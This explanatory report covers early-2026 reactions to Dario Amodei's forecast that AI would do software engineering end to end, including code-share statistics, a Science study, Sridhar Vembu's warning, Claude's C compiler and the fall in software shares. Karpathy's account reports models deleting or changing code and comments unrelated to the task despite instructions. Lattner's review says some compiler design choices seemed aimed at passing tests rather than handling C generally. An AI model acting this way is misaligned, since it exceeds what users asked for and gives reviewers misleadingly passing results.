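Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser, wrote on X that "the era of humans writing code is over". He posted this before Amodei's panel, although IBTimes UK later quoted it among the reactions to the forecast. *Stages of grief in AI development* (van Zonneveld, 2026) reproduces the post with the date 19 January. Even in California, that day ended at 9 a.m. Davos time on the 20th, three and a half hours before the panel began. The post is therefore independent evidence that some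 experienced programmers had already reached this view.

IBTimes UK also omitted the rest of Dahl's post, in which he said that software engineers still had work to do, but that "writing syntax directly is not it". His claim is close to Amodei's March 2025 forecast and does not go as far as the one Amodei made at Davos.

Van Zonneveld, who had helped build a company on Node.js, thought Dahl's claims were about 80% true and would soon be 99% true, but he still expected employers to need engineers for a long time to "herd agents and vouch for outcomes". The remaining work included choosing what order to build components in, deciding which tests an agent needed first, and picking when a person had to check the result. One person could also safely manage only a limited number of agents at once.

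### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy's account is more informative than Cherny's or roon's because he had recently been a sceptic and described the tools' faults in detail. Karpathy is a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI at Tesla. In February 2025 he coined "vibe coding" for prompting a model and accepting its code without reading it, and in February 2026 he favoured a different name for the professional version.

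In October 2025, Karpathy said of AI agents that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He complained that they had no functioning memory and could not reliably handle complex computer tasks, and he expected useful agents to take a decade. In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, and he was telling the agent in English what to write and making only edits and finishing touches himself. In late January he called this the biggest change to how he programmed in roughly two decades, and said that agents, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December.

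These percentages are Karpathy's impression of how he worked, and he did not present them as a count of lines. But the timing fits both Cherny's account and the release of Opus 4.5 in late November. Karpathy guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through something similar.

He still advised people to watch the models "like a hawk" when working on any code they cared about. The models had largely stopped making simple syntax errors, but they made conceptual mistakes like those of a hasty junior developer. Most often, a model made a wrong assumption about what the person wanted and acted on it without asking for clarification. It also did not point out inconsistencies or present alternatives, and it seldom objected to a bad instruction. addyo writes in the newsletter essay *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that a developer may not notice such a mistake until five pull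 requests later, when the rest of the design already depends on it.

A Hacker News thread started by bigwheels (2026) on 26 January contains more of Karpathy's list. The models left unused code behind and sometimes changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task, even after he had tried to prevent this with written instructions. They also made programs too complicated. A model might write 1,000 lines and, when he asked whether there was a simpler way, immediately cut them to 100. Measuring AI's contribution in lines would give the model ten times as much credit for the worse version.

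Several of these faults concern parts of the job other than writing code, such as finding out what someone needs, weighing designs and objecting to a poor plan. In a passage quoted in *Claude Code #4* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Karpathy also said that models were much better at filling in blanks than at "grand strategy".

Karpathy was nevertheless enthusiastic. He described watching an agent struggle with a problem for half an hour and then solve it, when a person would have given up long before. He found that agents worked best when he gave them a test to pass and let them keep trying, which agrees with what Hassabis had said about verification. Karpathy benefited mainly by being able to attempt more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before and code he had lacked the knowledge to write. But he noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly declining.

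He also feared that 2026 would bring a flood of code that was almost right. Cherny replied that he didn't expect one, because models would get better at writing clean code and repairing existing code. In the meantime, he recommended having the model review its code in a fresh session. This could plausibly catch unused code or needless complexity, but a fresh session gives the model no better way to determine what a customer wanted.

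The Hacker News user Macha, who had found earlier tools disappointing, wrote in the same thread that agents had finally become useful in early 2026. Macha could now describe a feature's architecture and requirements, let the agent write it, review the code and send it back with instructions. But some colleagues gave a stakeholder's requirements to an agent and shipped whatever passed the existing tests, without much understanding of it. They had come fairly close to handing over a task from end to end, which created more work for Macha and others who had to review what they submitted.

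### Comparing the figures

Cherny also wrote that "pretty much 100% of our code" was written by Claude Code and Opus 4.5. "Our" could mean his team or the whole of Anthropic. Nolan took it to mean the company, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her publication that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Cherny's number was therefore somewhat high on either reading. *Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code*, a set of notes on a later interview with him, quotes him as saying that Claude Code wrote "something like 80%" of Anthropic's code on average.

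Anthropic's figures had been disputed before. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported Amodei's 90% as the share for most teams, while *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share for the whole company was nearer half. If that estimate and the spokesperson's range are both roughly right, the share rose steeply within about three months. A better model could explain such a rise, but so could a different way of counting.

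Figures for other companies were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Kahn's range for software companies other than Anthropic was 25% to 40%. IBTimes UK repeated this range and attributed it to unnamed "estimates", so the two reports are probably not independent. In 2025, The Information had published estimates by Claude that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, where customers use it. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a poor source, but the distinction is useful because developers throw away much of what a model generates.

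Only one of the figures circulating that January came with a detailed published method. Daniotti and three colleagues (2026) estimated in the journal Science that AI wrote 29% of the new Python functions that American developers uploaded to GitHub.

| Source | Date of figure | Code covered | Share written by AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherny, in Nolan | January 2026 | His own | 100% | His statement on X |
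| Cherny, in addyo | January 2026 | "Our code": his team's or Anthropic's | "Pretty much 100%" | His statement on X |
| Anthropic spokesperson, in Nolan | January 2026 | All of Anthropic | 70% to 90% | Company statement |
| Anthropic spokesperson, in Nolan | January 2026 | Claude Code | About 90% | Company statement |
| Amodei, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | October 2025 | Most Anthropic teams | About 90% | His statement at a conference |
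| *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* | October 2025 | All of Anthropic | Nearer half | Partly private conversations with staff |
| Kahn, in Fortune | January 2026 | Other software companies | 25% to 40% | A journalist's summary |
| Claude, in The Information | 2025 | All code; code in production | About 40%; 20% to 25% | A chatbot's summary of surveys |
| Nadella, in Nolan | April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | His public statement |
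| Daniotti and colleagues | End of 2024 | Python functions by US developers on GitHub | 29% | Automated detection |

The figures cover different dates as well as different code. Nadella's figure was nine months old when Nolan compared it with Cherny's, and it predated Opus 4.5. The table therefore makes the gap between Anthropic and everyone else look larger than it was at any one time, though the gap was probably still large. Companies may also count differently. If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites a third of it, one company may credit AI with the whole function and another with only two-thirds.

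Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who admits to being a poor coder, also claimed that AI wrote 100% of his code, but his figure has little in common with Cherny's. His main project was a browser extension in a programming language he did not know, and it would have taken him vastly longer without AI.

Polls of developers were no clearer. Addyo reports a poll of 5,000 developers in which 44% wrote less than a tenth of their code by hand and another 26% wrote between a tenth and a half. The same essay later says 44% wrote more than nine-tenths by hand. The two claims can't both be right, because the first figures leave only 30% of developers who could have written more than half their code by hand.

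### The study in Science

Science published the study online on 22 January, two days after the panel. Daniotti and colleagues collected every contribution that 100,097 American users of GitHub had made to open-source projects in Python, a popular programming language, from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024. For comparison, they added random samples of 2,000 developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. In all, they extracted about 5 million functions from 31 million contributions. (A function is a self-contained block of code that performs one task.)

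GitHub does not record whether a person or a model wrote a function, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the difference. For examples of human work, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To get AI-written functions that did the same things, they had one language model describe each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model write a new function from the description. Using two models reduced the risk that the new version would copy features of the original. The classifier learned to distinguish the two by their wording, their comments and the way data moved through them.

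Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, neither of them in its training data, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work 96% of the time.

Even a small error rate can distort an estimate of this kind, because the classifier also flags some human functions. The preprint, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, describes the correction:

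*estimated AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 33.2% of all functions, the estimated share written by AI is (33.2 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 29%.

That was the estimate for the United States at the end of 2024. The estimates were 23% to 24% for Germany and France, about 20% for India, and lower for Russia and China. The American share had risen sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

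To estimate the effect on productivity, the researchers compared each developer's work at different times and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. Moving from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project. Experienced developers accounted for the entire gain, with a rise of 6.2%, while those early in their careers showed no statistically significant benefit, although they used AI more. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. This supports Kahn's objection to Ravi Kumar's optimism about graduates.

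The researchers also estimated that the gain was worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year, or 3.6% of the $637 billion to $1,063 billion they estimated American employers spend annually on labour for coding. If there was no gain outside Python, the value would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Experiments in which developers completed set tasks with and without AI had found larger effects, which would imply $38 billion to $167 billion.

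The study's biggest limitation for judging Amodei's forecast is that its data stop in December 2024, eleven months before Opus 4.5. The abstract still describes the 29% figure as current, and Nolan wrote that this share of functions was "now" AI-written. The figure is a baseline from before the change that Karpathy and Cherny were describing, so it doesn't contradict them.

The method has other limits. It covers only open-source Python, which may differ from private code such as a bank's, although the US figure was close to what Microsoft and Amazon had reported. According to the preprint, it counts only functions in which a contribution changed more than 80% of the lines, so it misses smaller edits. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots. Errors in measuring each developer's use of AI probably make the estimated gain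 too small. But comparing developers with themselves cannot fully establish that AI caused the gain, since someone starting an ambitious project might both use more AI and contribute more. Commit counts also don't measure code quality, which the researchers left for later work.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure of end-to-end work

Suppose a team completes ten tasks in a week and merges 1,000 lines of code, 900 of them written by models, so 90% of its new code is AI-written. But for each task, a person found out what was needed, specified it and reviewed the result before merging it. The models did none of the ten tasks end to end, so the share of tasks automated end to end is 0%. If the models had written the other 100 lines too, the share of AI-written code would be 100%, but the share of tasks automated end to end would still be 0%.

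The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. A second team might have an agent handle four small repairs by itself, from the customer's complaint to the working fix, with ten lines of code in each. People would write the other 960 lines by hand for the remaining six tasks. AI would then have written only 4% of the code but done 40% of the tasks end to end. This team would be better evidence for Amodei's forecast than the first, but it would rank far lower in a survey of AI-written code.

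A high share of AI-written code does not imply an equally large gain in output either. If an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and a model takes over all of it, the other 24 hours of work remain. Even if checking the model's code takes no extra time, the engineer can complete at most about 1.7 times as much work. In October, Amodei had said that Anthropic's teams were roughly ten times as productive. The post on his 90% forecast, quoted in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, includes a guess that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

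Checking takes time. Addyo cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI and Google's DORA research programme on teams that used AI heavily. These teams merged 98% more pull requests, but the pull requests were on average 154% larger and review times rose by as much as 91%. Addyo had also merged a feature Claude had written after only skimming it, and three days later could not explain how it worked. A team can save time by reviewing less, but then it needs another way to check that the software does what it should.

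The share of code written by AI did not measure the whole job, and Amodei and Cherny both acknowledged that people still did much of it. When Amodei defended his 90% figure in October, he said that a company where AI wrote that much of the code would usually need "just as many software engineers", with people concentrating on review, supervision and the harder problems. In February, Willison (2026) quoted Cherny explaining that Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone had to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and "decide what to build next".

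## Early February: a warning to programmers in India and a fall in software shares

Cherny and Dahl had stopped writing code by hand, but both thought software engineers still had work to do. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian business software company Zoho, was much less sure, and on 6 February he advised people who write code for a living, himself included, to start considering "alternative livelihoods". Two days earlier, shares in India's software exporters had their worst day in nearly six years, after Anthropic released a set of add-ons for legal, financial and other office work.

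### Vembu's posts

Vembu responded to a viral video clip of Amodei in a post on X, which IBTimes UK dates to 6 February. He told people to pay attention to Amodei because "he has the best coding tool in the world". India Today's *Anthropic CEO claims software engineering will be obsolete in 12 months* (2026) covered the post, but Amodei's words do not support its headline. The clip may not have come from the panel. India Today and The Hans India's *AI Could Replace Coding Jobs Within a Year, Warns Anthropic CEO* both quote a remark Amodei made to The Wall Street Journal about engineering leads who let Opus do the work.

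Anthropic's tools are a good reason to listen to Amodei about what models can do, but they do less to support his dates, since most reviewers had judged the forecast he made in March 2025 premature.

Vembu gave the advice about livelihoods in a separate post, about an app called 10 Minute Gita. The Federal's *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu warns coders to seek alternative careers amid AI boom* explains that Anish Moonka, a former chief of staff at the company Hike, wanted help reading the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, every day. He found no suitable app, so he made one with Claude Code. *'Start Considering Alternative Careers'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Moonka had no coding knowledge and finished within a week. Vembu also mentioned that Anthropic had used Claude to build "an entire C compiler", which he called no easy feat of engineering.

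Vembu said he was writing with "calm acceptance" and not in panic. In a follow-up post, he compared programmers with weavers, who did not benefit when clothes became plentiful and cheap. He said only that he wasn't confident the number of paid programming jobs would grow or even stay the same, which is much milder than the headlines about his post. His view still directly challenges the Jevons argument, because he agreed that there would be far more software but doubted that the people who make it would gain.

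Vembu had used the same comparison before Davos. In Business Today's *‘Machine looms have arrived’* (2026), published on 8 January, he described an experienced Zoho engineer who had used AI to build a security tool for machine code in one month. He estimated that three or four engineers would normally have needed nearly a year. This is only an employer's estimate of one project, but it is better evidence about professional work than Moonka's app, a small project he made for himself, knowing exactly what the user wanted.

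Vembu thought the outcome would depend on who owned the technology and collected rent on it, a view he developed in a long session with Google's Gemini chatbot. In the better case, technology would recede into the background and people would turn to family, soil, art and faith. In the worse case, a few owners would control everything.

### How Claude agents built a C compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Compilers are hard to write because one wrong translation can silently break the programs people build with them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is Anthropic's account of the project.

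Carlini, a researcher at the company, assigned 16 agents to write a compiler for the C language from scratch. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, and had no internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1,400 for each line of the finished program, so very little of their output ended up in the final code.

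The agents worked without a manager. A loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one. The agent chose a problem, usually the next most obvious one, and claimed it by writing a small text file so that no other agent would take it. It then worked on its own copy of the code, merged the result with the other agents' changes and released its claim. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

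Carlini spent most of the effort on the harness, the system of tests, tools and feedback around the agents. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code. Carlini also found that the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

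The agents' hardest problem was compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault lay in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This let each agent look for a different bug.

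The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. Opus 4.5, released in late November, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. An improvement this large in just over two months supports Amodei's claim about the speed of progress, and Carlini had not expected such a result so early in 2026.

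Calling it "an entire C compiler" slightly overstates what Claude built. On ordinary PC processors, the first stage of starting Linux needs a special kind of code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, still had bugs, and Anthropic used GCC's versions for its demonstration. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler's programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

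### What the compiler says about end-to-end work

Besides writing code, the agents divided up the work, found their own bugs and combined their changes over two weeks. Those tasks make up a large part of the middle of an engineering project, but the beginning of this one was unusually easy. Nobody had to find out what a customer wanted, because C has had a settled definition for decades. Earlier engineers had written thorough tests for it, and GCC was available as a reference for correct output. A hospital that wants a new booking system has no comparable definition, tests or reference program to give an agent.

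The project ran into trouble later in the job, with maintenance. An engineer who works end to end has to keep adding to a program without breaking it, and by Carlini's account the agents had nearly reached the limit of their ability to do this. The project therefore did not meet Amodei's forecast, which still had five to twelve months to run.

Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the project in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), published on 18 February. After reading its source history, he called it a real milestone and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, competent and close to the textbook. Several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general, and the reported bugs appeared to confirm that the compiler would do worse on code outside those tests.

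Lattner found nothing new in the design. Claude's training data clearly contained the code of GCC and of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, and Lattner thought the model had in effect translated large parts of both. Cutting off Claude's internet access could not prevent that. But Lattner, who had learned from GCC while building Clang, thought it ridiculous to hold this against Claude. Lattner expected cheaper programming to lead to more software rather than fewer programmers, though it was unclear who would maintain it all.

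### The replies to Vembu

Raghu Kishore Vempati, an engineering director at the consulting and technology company Capgemini, answered Vembu the same day. As quoted by Startup Pedia (2026), Vempati called the warning premature and said the compiler "isn't Engineering at all" but "statistical reconstruction". Lattner's review partly supports this description, but the description does little to show that the warning was premature. Claude's compiler can build a working Linux, however the model arrived at the code, and a client who needs standard software may not care whether its design is original.

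Vempati also objected that companies pay engineers to manage complexity and security, not to type. Many developers made the same point against Amodei. Vempati added that people could return to soil and philosophy only if AI already ran the world's supply chains and power grids without fault.

Other replies were more mixed. Akshay Saini, who teaches programming through the Namaste JavaScript series, disagreed and thought it a very bold statement from someone of Vembu's stature. Harveen Singh Chadha found it a bit extreme but expected a difficult five years and thought it wise to have a "Plan C and D". One user quoted in NDTV's *'Start Considering Alternative Livelihoods'* believed coding agents were already far more capable than human programmers, and that the remaining question was when people would accept what they produced. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had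 never checked themselves, because of an earlier career breaking into companies' systems to test their security.

### Why the warning mattered in India

In January, people arguing about H-1B visas on X had disagreed over which country's engineers would lose most. Vembu's warning raised a more serious concern for India, where IT services employ millions of people and engineering is a well-known route to a secure career. Companies such as Wipro and HCL Technologies write and maintain software for clients abroad. Much of their business depends on selling the time of engineers who earn less than those in the clients' countries.

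This way of charging makes them vulnerable even if AI never does an engineer's whole job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client pays $50,000 a year for each of 30 engineers, or $1.5 million. If coding agents let 10 engineers do the same work at the same rate, the bill would fall to $500,000. The supplier would need three times as much work to keep its revenue and its staff. It could charge for results instead of time and keep some of the saving, but rivals with the same agents would probably undercut it.

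South First's *Vembu's 'alternative livelihoods' warning jolts coders* (2026) reports a reply from the actor and entrepreneur Arvind Swamy, who thought the model based on headcount and cheap labour would break but software engineering would remain. The commentator Arnab Ray disagreed with talk of the profession's death and pointed out that it had survived automation before. Programmers once wrote low-level assembly code by hand, and when compilers took over much of that work, they moved on to harder problems. Both could be right, since Ray was describing the profession and Swamy was describing the companies that employ much of it in India.

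Amodei offered some reassurance in mid-February, when he opened Anthropic's office in Bengaluru. According to Telecom Live's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI could handle entire software coding process*, he expected people to move from writing code to supervising it, with productivity gains of up to a hundredfold. Such gains would help an engineer who always had more projects to work on, but they would make the problem in the example above far worse for a company that bills by the hour.

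Vembu's position shifted over the year. Business Today's *Don't obsess over coding* (2026) reported that in April he told engineers to keep their programming skills but concentrate on deep knowledge of a customer's field, which is what customers pay for. In August he said that India's IT industry, including Zoho, had created few jobs in recent years, though the Free Press Journal noted that Zoho had avoided layoffs. Hindustan Times' *‘We are not creating new jobs’* (2026) reported that he partly attributed the slow hiring to the cost of AI and data centres. A company can spend its recruitment budget on AI before AI can do a recruit's work, so slow hiring is poor evidence that AI can already do that work.

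By late October, Vembu had moved closer to the Jevons argument. In Prokerala's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now*, he warned that one person with AI might do the computer work of ten. But he did not expect the other nine to be left without work, because industries that could never afford software engineers might now hire them. He still thought the adjustment would be painful.

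### The fall in software shares

Anthropic's release of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, not Amodei's remark at Davos, set off the fall in software shares in early February. The company released the plug-ins on Friday 30 January, and the sharpest falls began the following Tuesday, two weeks after the panel. Reuters named one of the plug-ins, a new legal tool, as the trigger in both *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) and *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026). Zahn also attributed the fall to the plug-ins in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026), for ABC News.

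A plug-in adapts Cowork to a particular job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes one for sales, which could connect Claude to a company's customer records, teach it how the company sells and add commands for researching possible buyers. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) lists others for financial modelling and reviewing legal documents. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was among the companies whose shares fell most, which also suggests that the plug-ins, rather than a forecast about programmers, caused the fall.

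| Date | What fell | Size of the fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Thomson Reuters | 16%, its worst day ever | Reuters |
| 3 February | London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data | Nearly 13% | Reuters |
| Five sessions to 3 February | US software and services shares in the S&P 500 | Nearly 13% | Reuters |
| 4 February | India's software exporters | 6%, the worst day in nearly six years | Singh and Ahmed |
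| 5 February | US software and services shares in the S&P 500 | 4.6% | Singh and Ahmed |
| 28 January to 5 February | US software and services shares in the S&P 500 | About $1 trillion in market value | Singh and Ahmed |

The US software shares recovered 2% on Friday 6 February. By then they had trailed the wider market by nearly 24 percentage points over three months, close to the widest gap in three decades.

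The plug-ins accelerated a decline that had already begun. A North American software index fell 15% in January, its largest monthly fall since October 2008, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Wealth Advisor as *‘Get Me Out’*. The report mentioned the original release of Cowork that month as one cause. Another Bloomberg article, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), cited disappointing results from software companies. Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value in one day in late January. The $1 trillion figure is counted from two days before the plug-ins came out and probably includes Microsoft's loss, so it overstates their effect.

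Some investors were worried about coding as well as legal work. Fortune (2026) emphasized an argument by executives of the software company Palantir that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many suppliers could become irrelevant. Toby Ogg, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, also listed customers building their own software among the risks. This worry links the fall most closely to Amodei's forecast, because a company with few engineers can replace software it rents only if an AI agent can do most of an engineer's work.

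Mark Murphy, also of J.P. Morgan, called it "an illogical leap" to go from such plug-ins to every company writing and maintaining its own replacement for essential software. Carlini's difficulties with the compiler support his point about maintenance. But share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so good results in one quarter could not remove their doubts. On 5 February Thomson Reuters reported earnings largely in line with forecasts and raised its dividend, but its shares fell another 5.6%.

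### Huang's argument that AI will use existing software

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, rejected the investors' reasoning on 3 February at a Cisco conference in San Francisco. *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*, a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, quotes him calling the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world". He thought it obvious that a person or a robot would use existing tools rather than reinvent them. An agent that needs a customer's address, for example, would look it up in the company's existing database rather than build a new one.

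The compiler supports his argument fairly well. Anthropic spent almost $20,000 recreating a tool that anyone can download free, and the agents' version was worse and still relied on the original. The sales plug-in also depended on a company's existing customer records. But Nvidia sells chips for AI, so it had good reason to calm investors about AI's effects.

Huang's argument also leaves out how software companies charge. Many sell a subscription for each employee who uses the product. If one person with an agent does the work of five, the customer may keep the software but cancel four subscriptions. And even if customers keep using the same products, agents could take over the work of the engineers who make them.

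On 24 February Anthropic announced plug-ins that connected Cowork directly to products from Salesforce, Intuit and other companies whose business it had seemed to threaten. Software shares jumped but did not regain their earlier losses. The next day Huang told CNBC that investors were still wrong about software, as Khan (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff*.

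## The main objection from developers, and Amodei's reply

Most developers who disputed Amodei's forecast argued that writing code is only one part of software engineering. Simon Willison had said so in autumn 2025, and Raghu Kishore Vempati repeated it in a reply to Sridhar Vembu in early February. If they were right, an agent could write every line of a program and still leave most of the job to people. Amodei accepted much of this in an interview on 13 February, but he expected models to take over most of the other work too.

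### Grady Booch's answer to Amodei

Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, was probably the best-known engineer to answer Amodei directly. He co-created the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for describing a program's design. In early February, he was the guest on *The third golden age of software engineering*, an episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast. When the host, Gergely Orosz, told him Amodei had said that "software engineering will be automatable in 12 months", Booch called Amodei "profoundly wrong".

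This was the invented quotation that had spread on X in January. The episode's references link to the Entrepreneur article by Small, so Orosz probably took it from there. As a result, Booch argued mainly against the elimination of software engineering, which Amodei had not predicted for that year. But most of Booch's reasons apply equally to Amodei's actual forecast.

Booch thought Amodei fundamentally misunderstood the profession. In his view, code is one of an engineer's tools, and the job is to balance competing technical and human demands. He said nothing Amodei or his colleagues described dealt with that balancing. "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not," he told developers. Like Arnab Ray, he compared agents to the first compilers of the 1950s, which also automated the lowest level of the work. Some programmers feared for their skills when compilers arrived, but the profession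 grew from a few thousand people to millions.

Booch also thought that agents were good mainly at problems programmers had solved many times before, such as putting a web page in front of a database. He did not object to the tools and uses Claude regularly. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's transcript, he had wanted to make an interactive diagram of a social network, which required a JavaScript library he had never used. He asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, for the simplest possible version with five nodes, studied the code and then asked for changes in English. He believed this worked only because people had done the same thing hundreds of times. Two weeks later, Chris Lattner published a review of Claude's C compiler in which he found a similar dependence on earlier work. The limit is real, but much paid programming consists of familiar problems.

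The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. A compiler translates a program whose behaviour a person has already specified exactly, whereas Cursor received a loose request and settled many of the details itself. Booch compared using Cursor to telling a colleague what he wanted and having them code it, but that colleague would be a software engineer. So in his own example, an agent does a small part of an engineer's job, including making some of the decisions.

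Booch did expect some people to lose their jobs, and not only those who write simple phone apps. He called the delivery pipeline, the chain of systems that tests a program and puts it into use, "low hanging fruit" for automation because it is messy and complicated. Maintaining these systems is part of operating software, so he agreed with Amodei that agents would take over some of the work other than writing code. He advised the people affected to learn to manage whole systems, a skill he expected to be in greater demand.

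### What critics thought would remain

On 22 February, a developer with more than twenty years' experience of building and running systems in finance and other fields made a similar case, in the essay that described the first reaction to Amodei as either panic or dismissal. The developer accepted that AI was automating the work of turning a settled solution into code, but said that this "was never the hard part". In the developer's experience, expensive failures came less often from bad code than from decisions by people who did not understand the business, the security risks or the cost of maintenance.

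Before anyone writes code, someone has to find out what problem the software should solve and what constraints it must meet, including those nobody has thought to mention. Someone then has to choose an architecture, which determines what each part of the program does and how the parts communicate. The design also has to account for who might attack the system and what they would want. A team may leave a feature out of the first version, but it should avoid choices that make the feature impossible to add later. After release, engineers have to keep the system running as the number of users grows, and explain its design to colleagues who join years later. An agent's code can pass every test even if the team has made a mistake in any of this work.

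According to the essay, agents could not take over such decisions because the necessary knowledge lies in the organisation, its regulators and the memory of its staff. This is a serious obstacle at a bank with fifteen-year-old software and poor documentation. But a newly hired engineer also lacks this knowledge and acquires it by reading and asking questions. An agent can read faster than any new employee, though it is much less certain that it can work out what nobody has written down and whom to ask.

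Better models do not remove the need for accountability. If a payment system loses customers' money, the company needs a person who can answer for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, later made a broader version of this argument in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026). They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that greater capability alone will not be enough to compress the other two. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, made a similar point to Platformer about the "last mile" of human work.

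If the developers are right, companies would still employ people to choose projects and take responsibility for them, even if a model could pass any test of engineering skill. That would limit how far companies use AI and how many engineers they dismiss. It would contradict Amodei's claim about capability only if choosing projects and taking responsibility for them count as part of what engineers do "end to end".

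### The time-share calculation

Developers often expressed the objection as arithmetic. Amdahl's law is the computer science principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a developer's essay, illustrates it with a recipe that needs 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes, only 23% less.

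Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If agents do all the coding without taking any of the engineer's time, the same work takes the engineer 28 hours. The engineer can then do at most 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.43, times as much work in a week. Running more agents doesn't raise this limit, because the engineer still has to do the other 28 hours of work.

The gain is smaller if someone has to check the code. If agents reduce coding to 1 hour but add 3 hours of review, the week's work takes 28 + 1 + 3 = 32 hours, and the engineer gets 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25 times as much done. With 11 extra hours of review, there would be no gain.

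Twelve hours is a reasonable assumption but not an established fact. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the consulting firm Bain found writing and testing code took up 25% to 35% of software development. The article also quotes Orosz, who wrote that the speed of typing code "has never been the bottleneck for software development". An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts coding at about 20% of the job, though its author concedes it is unclear whether this includes debugging.

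The lowest estimate comes from Microsoft. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 of the company's developers in India and the United States about how they had spent their last five working days. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of an ideal week on coding. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, which ran in mid-2024 during a security drive that may have changed their usual routine.

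At the other extreme, *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure of more than 60% for coding, defined broadly to include debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The result therefore depends heavily on how coding is defined.

| Source of the estimate | Share of work | Hours in a 40-hour week | Most work possible if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | About 11% | 4.4 | 1.12 times |
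| O'Reilly | About 20% | 8 | 1.25 times |
| Bain, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools* | 25% to 35% | 10 to 14 | 1.33 to 1.54 times |
| Broad definition, in *Knowledge Activation* | More than 60% | More than 24 | More than 2.5 times |

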